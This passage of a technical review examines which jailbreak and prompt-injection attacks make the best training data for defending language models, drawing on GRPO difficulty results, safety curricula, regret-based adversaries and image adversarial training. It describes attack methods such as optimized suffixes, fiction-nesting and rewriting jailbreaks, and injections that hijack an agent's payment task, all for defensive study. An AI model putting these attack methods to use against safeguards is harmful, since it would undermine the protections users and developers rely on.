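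Neither paper studied attacks, so applying their results to red-teaming is an inference. Those results suggest that a developer with only a few attacks should include some that the model nearly resists, while one with a large collection can favor the strongest. The size of the collection could be misleading, though, if most of the attacks are near-copies. A model that has had safety training may also have learned the rough boundary already.

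### When every response fails

In reinforcement learning, an example can be so hard that the model learns nothing from it at all. He and colleagues trained their baseline defenders with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is also the method behind RL-Hammer and PISmith. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt earns a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

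advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent attempts a contaminated task eight times, earning a reward of 1 twice and 0 six times. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each good attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. If all eight attempts earn 0, or all eight earn 1, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

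*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a uniform group. If attempts are independent and the attack succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is usable, meaning that it contains both outcomes, with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This assumes that an attempt earns 0 when the attack succeeds and 1 when it fails:

| Attack success rate | Usable groups of 8 | Usable groups of 32 |
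|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

An attack that works 99% of the time gives the defender as few usable groups as one that works 1% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to be usable, but those in the last column require four times as many attempts per task.

GRPO gives a success more weight when it is rare within its group. A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) cites earlier work on how this formula amplifies rare successes. With a very strong attack, however, most groups contain no success to amplify.

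For prompt injections, p must also include attempts in which the agent resists the attack but fails to finish the user's task. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent finishes the user's task in 60% of the rest. Only 12% of attempts then earn a reward, and the share of usable groups of eight drops from 83% to 64%. A weak agent therefore stops learning at a lower attack success rate (ASR) than a capable one.

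The calculation follows from the algorithm, so it holds for safety training as well as mathematics, provided the reward is all or nothing. With a graded reward, such as the harmfulness scale that Wallace and colleagues use for jailbreaks, the defender can still learn from eight harmful answers if some are more harmful than others.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case with 190 math problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model became the main influence on the updates.

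### Filtering by difficulty

Developers can avoid uniform groups by choosing prompts of suitable difficulty. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 16 times during training and kept the problem only if its success rate fell within a set range. They prove that a lower bound on how far the best policy lies from the current one is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training a model with 3 billion parameters:

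| Problems kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Solved at least once but not every time | 27.3% |
| Solved 20–80% of the time | 29.8% |
| Solved 30–70% of the time | 30.1% |
| Solved 40–60% of the time | 29.9% |

Keeping the 30–70% range raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The 3-billion-parameter model also beat the best validation score from unfiltered training in less than half as many steps.

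Removing problems from only one end of the range gave between 23.8% and 25.9%, worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues think the model needs a balance of successes to reinforce and failures to discourage. But the theory doesn't explain why removing only the problems the model never solved lowered the average to 24.9%, since those problems had nothing to contribute. Differences of about a point may be noise, because one of the five tests seems to have just 30 questions, so a single answer on it changes the average by two-thirds of a point.

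The timing of the filter mattered too. When Bae and colleagues selected problems once, before training, using the starting model's own success rate, the average was 26.3%, the same as without a filter. Using a larger model's success rate gave 28.4%. A red team's ASR is also measured before training. An attack that worked 95% of the time on the undefended model may work 50% of the time after some training on other attacks, and would then be close to ideal for GRPO. Applying this result to attacks is an inference, because Bae and colleagues tested only mathematics.

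Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seem to contradict the preference for medium difficulty. They measured how often three models solved each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and trained each model with GRPO on a different tenth of them. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
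|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

They explain this by the same mechanism. The models soon solved the easy problems every time and stopped learning from them, while the hard problems kept producing both successes and failures. On Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth had usable groups, compared with 4% on the easiest. So the "hard" problems here were ones the model could learn to solve sometimes. Training on the hardest tenth also beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, much less than its lead over the easiest tenth.

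*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a language model was built, traces most stalls in the model's reinforcement learning to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, or faulty checking that rewarded a shortcut. By analogy, a strong attack could be better training material than a weak one if the defender sometimes resists it or soon learns to. In jailbreak training, an obvious shortcut would be to refuse everything.

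Training can skip tasks that are still too hard or make them easier. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and so reaches the same performance sooner. But it has to generate answers to the prompts it discards. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this extra work by predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in an easier form, and reports that up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training this way, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. Red-teamers could similarly make an attack easier to defend against, for instance by stopping its optimization early.

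When every answer in a group is wrong, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one with a correct answer from earlier in training, if there is one. This might suit safety training especially well, because the developer often has a safe response even when the model has never produced one.

These gains may not carry over to other training setups. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found that changing the learning rate, or the balance between the number of prompts and answers per prompt, could affect which selection method looked better.

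### The same attack under supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the safe response, so the model can learn from an attack it has never resisted. If we assume for simplicity that there is only one safe response and the model gives it whenever the attack fails, the model's loss on that response is −ln(1 − ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate. This loss is 0.01 for an attack that works 1% of the time, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%.

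The strongest attack therefore produces the largest loss and pushes the model hardest toward the safe response. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the same attack usually wouldn't push the model at all. Whether very strong attacks teach the model less thus depends on the training method. Both methods have little to correct when an attack almost never works.

The loss on a real response is harder to interpret, because a model can word a refusal in many ways and is penalized for preferring a different wording. A large loss also doesn't guarantee useful learning, as the work on reducible loss showed. The advantage disappears if the developer takes safe responses from the model's own answers to the attack, because an attack that always works produces no safe answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* had to drop such prompts for this reason.

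The only direct comparison on the same attacks comes from He and colleagues. When they trained Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the number of broken test pairs fell by 14 with PISmith's data, but by only 5 with data from RL-Hammer, which had succeeded less often. This fits the idea that stronger attacks lose more of their value under reinforcement learning.

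However, this support is weak. He and colleagues don't report how many groups had uniform rewards. They saved each attack once it had worked, so its success rate over repeated attempts is unknown. Supervised fine-tuning on PISmith's data also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, which may explain some of its resistance to attacks. And PIPETTE-Red had an even higher training ASR than PISmith, yet its data worked well with reinforcement learning. A better experiment would train defenders by both methods on equally varied attacks with known success rates, such as 50% and 99%.

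### A curriculum tested on safety training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested easy-first training on safety directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train models on pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, making the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one. They counted a pair as easy if the model's own answer before this training resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. The three models each had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and their built-in safety training had been removed.

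Many labels were wrong in the two public datasets that Kumar and colleagues started with. In one, the response marked as better was unsafe in 82% of pairs. In the other, the response marked as worse was safe in 87%. They kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

They compared random order with four kinds of curriculum. One used a fixed order from easy to hard. Another drew from a pool that began with the easiest pairs and gradually took in harder ones. A third split the data into three stages of rising difficulty, and after each stage updated the reference model, which DPO uses to limit how far training moves the model. The last, which Kumar and colleagues call Staged-Competence, used a growing pool within each stage. The figures are averages over the three models, with three safety benchmarks in the middle column and two jailbreaks in the last:

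| Training order | Harmful responses | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Fixed, easy to hard | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Three stages, random within each | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Growing pool | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Three stages, growing pool in each | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Across five jailbreaks, the full method cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 1 to 3 points. Kumar and colleagues trained every model three times from different random seeds, so these results are more reliable than most in this area.

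Changing only the order accounts for only about 4 points of the 13.6-point gain on harmful responses. The growing pool also changes how often each pair is used. After a fraction t of training, the pool holds roughly the easiest √t of the pairs. If the program draws evenly from the pool, a pair with difficulty rank d, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, comes up about 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. The hardest tenth therefore come up about a tenth as often as average. Some of the improvement may come from largely skipping the hardest pairs, which could include mislabeled ones that the filter missed.

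Kumar and colleagues did not try a hard-first order, so their experiment doesn't show that such an order would have been worse. They also drew the pairs from general safety datasets and defined difficulty as something other than an attack's success rate. A developer could reasonably conclude that some easy material helps a model that starts with no safety training, but the experiment doesn't settle which jailbreaks or injections to train on.

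### Adversaries that propose impossible tasks

When a program invents tasks instead of drawing them from a fixed collection, its reward determines how hard they become. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies this with an adversary that builds mazes for a learning agent. If the adversary is rewarded only when the agent fails, its simplest strategy is to wall off the goal, which produces a maze the agent can't solve and learns nothing from.

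Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the adversary for regret:

regret = (second agent's score) − (learning agent's score)

In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the regret is zero. The adversary does best with a maze that the second agent can solve and the learning agent can't. Because the agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, the best choice is the easiest such maze. As the learning agent improves, the adversary has to find harder ones, which produces a curriculum without anyone designing it.

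Dennis and colleagues also tested the agents on mazes designed by people. Agents trained with PAIRED solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and the Maze maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded when they failed solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials. In a separate experiment with a simulated hopping robot, the adversary rewarded for failure drove the robot's reward to zero once the adversary could push as hard as the robot.

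A red-teamer rewarded only for success resembles the adversary that walls off the goal. The comparison is imperfect for jailbreaks, because a model can always refuse, even if the current one never does. But an injection can make the user's task impossible. If hostile text replaces the only copy of an account number that the user wants the agent to pay, no agent can finish the task, and the usual reward gives no credit for stopping to ask the user.

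An invented example shows how regret would rank three injections. The middle columns give the share of attempts in which each defender earns its reward:

| Injection | Defender in training | Second defender | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to handle | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hard but manageable | 10% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mostly harmless | 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

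Rewarding attacks for making the defender fail ranks the impossible injection first, whereas regret ranks it last. Dennis and colleagues worked with mazes and a robot, so applying regret to red-teaming is an inference from their results. PIPETTE-Red's coverage reward doesn't serve the same purpose as regret, because it depends on whether a successful attack is new, not on whether any defender could have handled it.

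Regret can miss problems that training could fix. If both defenders are vulnerable to a new strategy, the regret is zero, and the red-teamer would have no reason to report it. The second defender therefore needs some advantage over the one in training. For prompt injections, the developer could give it a hint. He and colleagues expect that even an undefended agent could often finish the user's task safely if the user pointed out the planted text and told the agent to ignore it. PIPETTE-Blue uses such a hint, but He and colleagues did not try using one to calculate the attacker's reward.

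## Whether the strongest attacks make the best training examples

Researchers who build image classifiers have a precise argument for training on the strongest attack available, and many experiments that test it. The attacker changes an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers set a limit on the size of the changes in advance. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each color value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

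### Training against the worst case

Let B(x) stand for all the images that an attacker can make from an image x within the limit. Standard adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimize

Σ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)

The sum runs over the training images, y is an image's correct label, and ℓ is the loss of the model f_θ. In this min-max objective, the attacker picks the version of each image that gives the highest loss, and the developer adjusts the model to lower that loss.

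Training uses the worst version because no other version has a higher loss. If the highest loss in B(x) is 0.3, the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 74% on every image in B(x), so no attack within the limit can change its answer. A low loss on a milder version would not guarantee a low loss on the rest.

No one can check every image in B(x), so developers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates which direction of change would raise the loss, moves every pixel slightly that way, pulls back any pixel past the limit, and repeats this perhaps 10 or 20 times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that a model trained to resist PGD should resist every attack that uses the same kind of gradient information, and reports that such models resisted a wide range of other attacks.

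However, the guarantee applies to a finished model, and the strongest attack on a half-trained model may not be the best example to train it on next.

### Stopping the attack once it works

Suppose PGD changes a photo of a cat until the model calls it a dog with 55% confidence, and a few steps later with 99% confidence. Standard adversarial training uses the later image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, propose using the earlier one, and call this friendly adversarial training. They replace the maximum with

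min over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y), subject to ℓ(f(x′), y) − min over labels k of ℓ(f(x′), k) ≥ ρ

The condition is that the model scores a wrong label above the correct one by at least ρ. Among the images that meet it, the method picks the one with the lowest loss, which is the mildest attack that clearly succeeds. If the method finds no successful attack, it uses the image with the highest loss, as in standard training.

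The method runs PGD, checks the model's answer before each step, and stops τ steps after the first mistake. With τ = 0, it stops at the first mistake. If τ equals the full number of steps, it is the same as standard adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit with what they call cross-over mixture. A long attack can push a cat so far past the boundary that it lands among the ordinary dogs, which makes it hard for the model to classify both the original and the attacked images correctly. To look for this mixing, they trained a small network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted the activity of one of its inner layers. The two classes were clearly separate for the original images, heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, and much less mixed when the attack stopped at the first mistake.

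The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a large network. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test images attacked with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% |

With the same limit, the milder attacks gave 2 points more clean accuracy and about the same robustness; the 0.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for standard training from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the training. When they added early stopping to TRADES, another training method, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.6% and robust accuracy fell from 56.6% to 56.0%.

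The third row shows a real gain in robustness, but the attacker could make larger changes during training, so these attacks were stronger in one way and milder in another. Standard training works poorly when the limit on changes is this large. In tests on a smaller network, its robust accuracy dropped sharply once the limit passed about 15/255, while friendly training held up better.

Models trained on the mildest attacks (τ = 0) had the highest clean accuracy but were less robust than those trained with slightly longer attacks. Beyond about τ = 2, robustness stopped improving and clean accuracy kept falling.

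Friendly attacks also succeed about as often as the full ones, because they follow the same path and stop only after a success, so attack success rate (ASR) would not distinguish the two. The experiment is therefore evidence against pushing an attack further once it works, but it provides little evidence about whether an attack that works 90% of the time is better training material than one that works 30% of the time.

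### The 10,000 hardest images

Zhang and colleagues changed the attack and kept the images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, did the reverse. They recorded each image's loss under attack throughout training and took the average, L(x). They then defined a difficulty score,

d(x) = P(L(x) < L(z)) + ½ P(L(x) = L(z))

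where z is an image drawn at random from the same set. An image with a lower average loss than 90% of the others scores 0.9, so the easiest images score close to 1 and the hardest close to 0. The scores hardly depended on the network or the length of training. Changing either moved an image's score by 0.02 to 0.04 on average, compared with 0.17 when Liu and colleagues replaced the PGD attack with unaltered images.

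They then trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images: the easiest, a random selection, or the hardest, with equal numbers from each class. All three networks faced PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255. The network trained on the easiest images kept a steady test performance to the end of training. The network trained on random images showed robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Training on the hardest images failed, with robust accuracy staying close to the 10% expected from guessing. Using other optimizers or making 600 passes through the data instead of 200 did not fix this.

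The failure depended on the strength of the attack. Networks trained on the hardest images with no attack, or with a weak one-step attack, learned something useful. As Liu and colleagues raised the limit on the attacker in stages, overfitting on both the random and the hardest images steadily worsened.

They also prove a result for a much simpler model, a linear classifier that separates two classes of points. The points come from several groups. In group k, the centers of the two classes lie at r_k and −r_k along a line, with random scatter around them, so a group with a larger r_k is easier. If the classifier trains only on group l, its expected error under attack, over all the groups, is

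R = Σ p_k Φ(r_k g(r_l) − ε)

Here p_k is the share of test points from group k, ε is the attacker's limit, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The function g measures how closely the learned direction matches the true line between the classes. Since g grows with r_l, training on an easier group gives a lower error. In a hard group, the scatter is large compared with the distance between the centers, so the classifier fits more of the scatter. Liu and colleagues also prove that the advantage of easy training data grows with ε, which matches their experiments.

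The theorem requires far more dimensions than training points, so it applies when data is scarce, which is also when Sorscher and colleagues found that easy examples work best. The theorem doesn't cover plentiful data or training sets that mix easy and hard points.

Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound on how sharply a deep network's output can change when its input changes slightly. The bound was about 39 times higher after training on the hardest images than after training on the easiest, which suggests a more fragile model.

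Bad labels may explain part of the failure. Liu and colleagues found that most of the hardest images were ambiguous and some were mislabeled, whereas the easiest images in each class looked much alike. Labeling errors should be rarer among hard attacks on a language model.

Hard images could still help. Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and gradually added harder ones to the training set. The larger sets gave better models if training stopped when robustness peaked on a separate validation set. Without early stopping, the extra images did not reliably help. Giving hard images less weight also worked. In a fast form of adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 46.2% under AutoAttack, a demanding test that combines four attacks.

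Red-team results don't separate an example's hardness from an attack's strength. An attack may have a high ASR because its method is strong, or because the red team paired it with requests the model was already likely to answer. Friendly training concerns the method, while the experiments by Liu and colleagues correspond more closely to the choice of requests.

### Training attacks that are too weak

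The best evidence for strong training attacks comes from what happens without them. A cheap alternative to PGD is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates the gradient once and takes a single large step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on several versions of it and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

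| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The zeros are examples of catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy rises normally at first, then suddenly drops to 0% even on the training images. A one-step attack assumes the loss keeps rising in a straight line from the starting point. The model can learn to defeat that step by making the loss curve near the starting point, but this leaves it vulnerable to an attack that recalculates the direction at each step.

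Wong and colleagues conclude that defenders don't need to train against strong attacks, as long as the training attacks cover the full range of changes an attacker can make. They think the random start provides that coverage because it produces changes of many sizes instead of only the largest. One-step training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD, but PGD still produced the most robust model in the table, by 4.6 points.

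Later work found that the random start is an unreliable fix. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that with a limit of 16/255, one-step training from a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for training on PGD. It attributes the random start's benefit to smaller average changes, which make the straight-line assumption more accurate, rather than to greater variety. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse, from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training without a random start recovered from repeated collapses when researchers switched to PGD for a few batches each time.

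These results seem to support the usual assumption that models learn more from more successful attacks. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) even states that, in fast adversarial training, a model's robustness is directly related to the success rate of the training attacks. Part of that relationship probably comes from the collapse. Once the model has learned to defeat the one-step attack, almost every training attack fails, although PGD can still break the model easily.

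A friendly attack is weak because it stops once it finds a real mistake, but that mistake always gives the model something to correct. After a collapse, the one-step attack finds no mistakes even though many exist. Training attacks therefore need to succeed against the current model, but experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks need not cause the highest possible loss.

### Blaming the easy examples

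Robust overfitting is less sudden than catastrophic overfitting and occurs even with PGD. Liu and colleagues attribute it to hard images. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to each image's current loss under attack. Robust overfitting was still severe when they removed the high-loss images, but it disappeared when they removed the low-loss ones.

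They think the model becomes more robust during training, so an attack that once fooled it becomes too mild, and continuing to fit such examples does harm. Most of the damage came from images whose loss fell into the low range only after the 100th of 200 passes, when the learning rate drops, rather than from images that were already easy.

This detail may partly reconcile the two papers. An image with a high average loss over training can have a low loss by the end, so Liu and colleagues might call it hard while Yu and colleagues call it easy. Liu and colleagues found that overfitting begins when the loss on the hard images starts falling quickly, so both papers could be describing a model that memorizes images that once had a high loss. But this doesn't explain why overfitting persisted when Yu and colleagues removed the high-loss images shortly before it normally begins, since that should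 have removed many of the images Liu and colleagues blame.

Yu and colleagues did not want to throw data away, so they looked for ways to raise the loss on low-loss images. One version multiplies each low loss until it reaches a set minimum, which makes the model train harder on those images. The other slightly changes the model's weights in a direction that raises the loss on them. The minimum for CIFAR-10 was 1.5, so a "low" loss includes cases where the model gives the correct label a probability of only 23%. The table gives robust accuracy at its best point in training and at the end, under two tests:

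| Training | PGD, best | PGD, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.3% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| Multiplied losses | 56.9% | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Changed weights | 58.5% | 57.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Changing the weights nearly eliminated robust overfitting and improved robustness under both PGD and AutoAttack. Multiplying the losses appeared to help under PGD but made the model far less robust under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues expected this, because earlier work had shown that scaling the loss leaves a model open to a particular kind of attack.

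### A gain that disappeared under a better test

That earlier work concerned a method for giving hard images more weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so they should concentrate on the images closest to the boundary between classes. It measures closeness by κ, the number of PGD steps that fail before the model makes a mistake, and gives each image the weight

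½ × [1 + tanh(λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K))]

where K is the maximum number of steps and λ is a setting that shifts the weights up or down. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that holds out for 2 steps has a weight close to 1, one that holds out for 5 steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that holds out for 8 has a weight close to 0. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1. A developer who trains mainly on the requests that are easiest to jailbreak would be doing something similar.

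The reported results were impressive, with a robust accuracy of 53.8% compared with 46.7% for standard training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then tried a modified attack. A classifier produces a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. While building the attack, Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the scores by 10. This leaves the model's answer the same, because the highest score is still the highest, but it changes the gradients that PGD follows. The last column is the lowest robust accuracy across this attack, ordinary PGD and a longer version of each:

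| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | PGD with scaled scores | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Friendly | 88.2% | 46.8% | 68.6% | 45.8% |
| Geometry-aware | 85.5% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

The geometry-aware method went from 7 points ahead to almost 3 behind. Its weighting had made the gradients less useful to ordinary PGD without removing the model's weaknesses. Friendly training kept its advantage in clean accuracy and stayed within half a point of standard training on the lowest result.

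Liu and colleagues cite this reversal to support their advice to avoid fitting hard examples, but the support is weaker than it seems, because the method that multiplied losses gave extra weight to easy examples and failed in much the same way. Rescaling the loss may have caused both failures, whichever examples got the extra weight. The two failures clearly show how far a weak test can mislead a developer about the value of training data, since both methods would have looked like large improvements if judged by ordinary PGD alone.

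### Short attacks as training for long ones

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the optimized suffixes used to train language models against attacks have to be. The paper measures length in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. Longer suffixes tend to be stronger attacks, but finding them takes more memory and time.

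They first prove a result for a simplified model, a single-layer linear transformer. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a numerical prediction problem, each described by d numbers, followed by M more examples that an attacker can alter within a limit. The model trains on M_train altered examples and faces M_test of them afterwards. Its error under attack is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

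where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". Only the last term depends on the length of the attacks. If the attacker makes the attack four times as long, M_test² grows 16-fold. The defender can cancel this by doubling the length used in training, because M_train⁴ then grows 16-fold too. Training length therefore has to grow only with the square root of the attack's length.

The result is an upper bound on the error, so the true error could follow a different pattern. The proof also assumes that the attacked part is not much longer than the rest of the prompt and that the attacker changes numbers instead of choosing words.

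Fu and colleagues then trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens. They generated the suffixes with GCG, a standard program for finding them. They attacked each model with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even for 120-token attacks. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

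If the theory is right, the ASR should rise with √M_test / M_train. The table gives the correlation between the two for two of the models, with four other programs that also write suffixes:

| Test attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, also used in training | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models when the same program generated the training and test attacks, but it was often weak or absent when different programs did. For AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, Fu and colleagues explain that training brought the ASR close to zero in most cases, which left little variation to measure. For BEAST and GCQ, they suggest that training on one attack may not generalize well to others, and that developers may need to train on several.

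Training on longer suffixes generally lowered the success rate of suffix attacks. But most of the benefit came from the first increases in length, so a developer can often skip generating the strongest attacks.

Two jailbreaks that don't use suffixes give a better idea of training value, because they differ most from the training data. In one, another language model keeps rewriting the request. The other hides the request inside layers of fiction. The table gives their ASR after training on suffixes of different lengths:

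| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Rewriting, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| Fiction, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Fiction, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suffix training helped a great deal against both the fiction and rewriting attacks. On Vicuna, training with longer suffixes helped more against fiction, up to 20 tokens. Longer suffixes didn't consistently help against rewriting, and on both models the 50-token version did slightly worse than the 5-token version. With 100 requests, differences of this size could be due to chance. But if stronger suffixes were reliably better training data, the 50-token version should have done better than the 5-token version.

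Some of the improvement may reflect over-refusal. Fu and colleagues found that the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell but stayed close to or above that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. That test would not show whether the models had started refusing harmless fiction.

### From a fixed set to open-ended attacks

The argument for training on the worst case depends on knowing the set of possible attacks. In image research, the researcher defines that set, B(x), and PGD searches it fairly well. A model that resists the worst image in B(x) resists every other image in it, but the argument doesn't cover images outside it, such as a rotated photo if the rotation changes the pixels by more than the limit allows.

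A red team's strongest jailbreak is only the strongest it has found. Suppose a red team knows about suffixes and role-play, but attackers can also use ciphers. By the min-max argument, a model that resists the best suffix might also resist weaker ones, but that argument doesn't extend to ciphers. Jailbreaks also differ in kind, unlike image attacks within one limit, which can be ranked by the loss they cause. A developer who keeps only the strongest jailbreaks may therefore end up with many copies of one strategy.

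"Strongest" also means different things in the two fields. Adversarial training for images builds new attacks against the current model at every step, while a red team usually measures attack success rate (ASR) once, on the model before training. The results on catastrophic overfitting suggest that developers who train on a fixed collection of attacks should check whether those attacks still succeed as training goes on, and test with other attacks if they stop working.

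A picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels should still be labeled a cat, but rewriting a request can change its correct label. An attacker who keeps rewriting a dangerous request may eventually produce a harmless one, and a model trained to refuse it would learn the wrong response. Even when the request is still dangerous, it may look so much like ordinary requests that training the model to refuse it makes the model refuse more of those too. This resembles the mixing of classes that Zhang and colleagues found. It would also fit *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, which found that training on the harder prompts caused more over-refusal. That experiment varied the prompts, not how much an attacker had rewritten each one, so the comparison is only suggestive.

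The advice to test with strong attacks carries over more easily. Wong and colleagues defend training on weak attacks but insist on evaluating with strong ones, and the reversal that Hitaj and colleagues found shows why. Wallace and colleagues followed the same rule by keeping the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks for testing.

Friendly training would be simple to try on language models. For each request and strategy, an automated red-teamer that revises its drafts could save the first draft that works and the most harmful one it finds. A developer could train one defender on the first successful drafts and another on the most harmful ones, then compare their resistance to held-out attacks and their refusals of harmless requests. Because the two training sets would match in size, requests and strategies, any consistent difference would come from how far the attacker had pushed each attack.

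## Text examples written by people to fool a model

A program can search systematically for small changes to an image, but writing a new question or sentence takes more imagination. Researchers have therefore often paid people to write text that a model gets wrong. In adversarial data collection, a person writes an example, sees at once how a model responds, and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake. In the strictest version, researchers keep only the examples that fooled the model and train on those.

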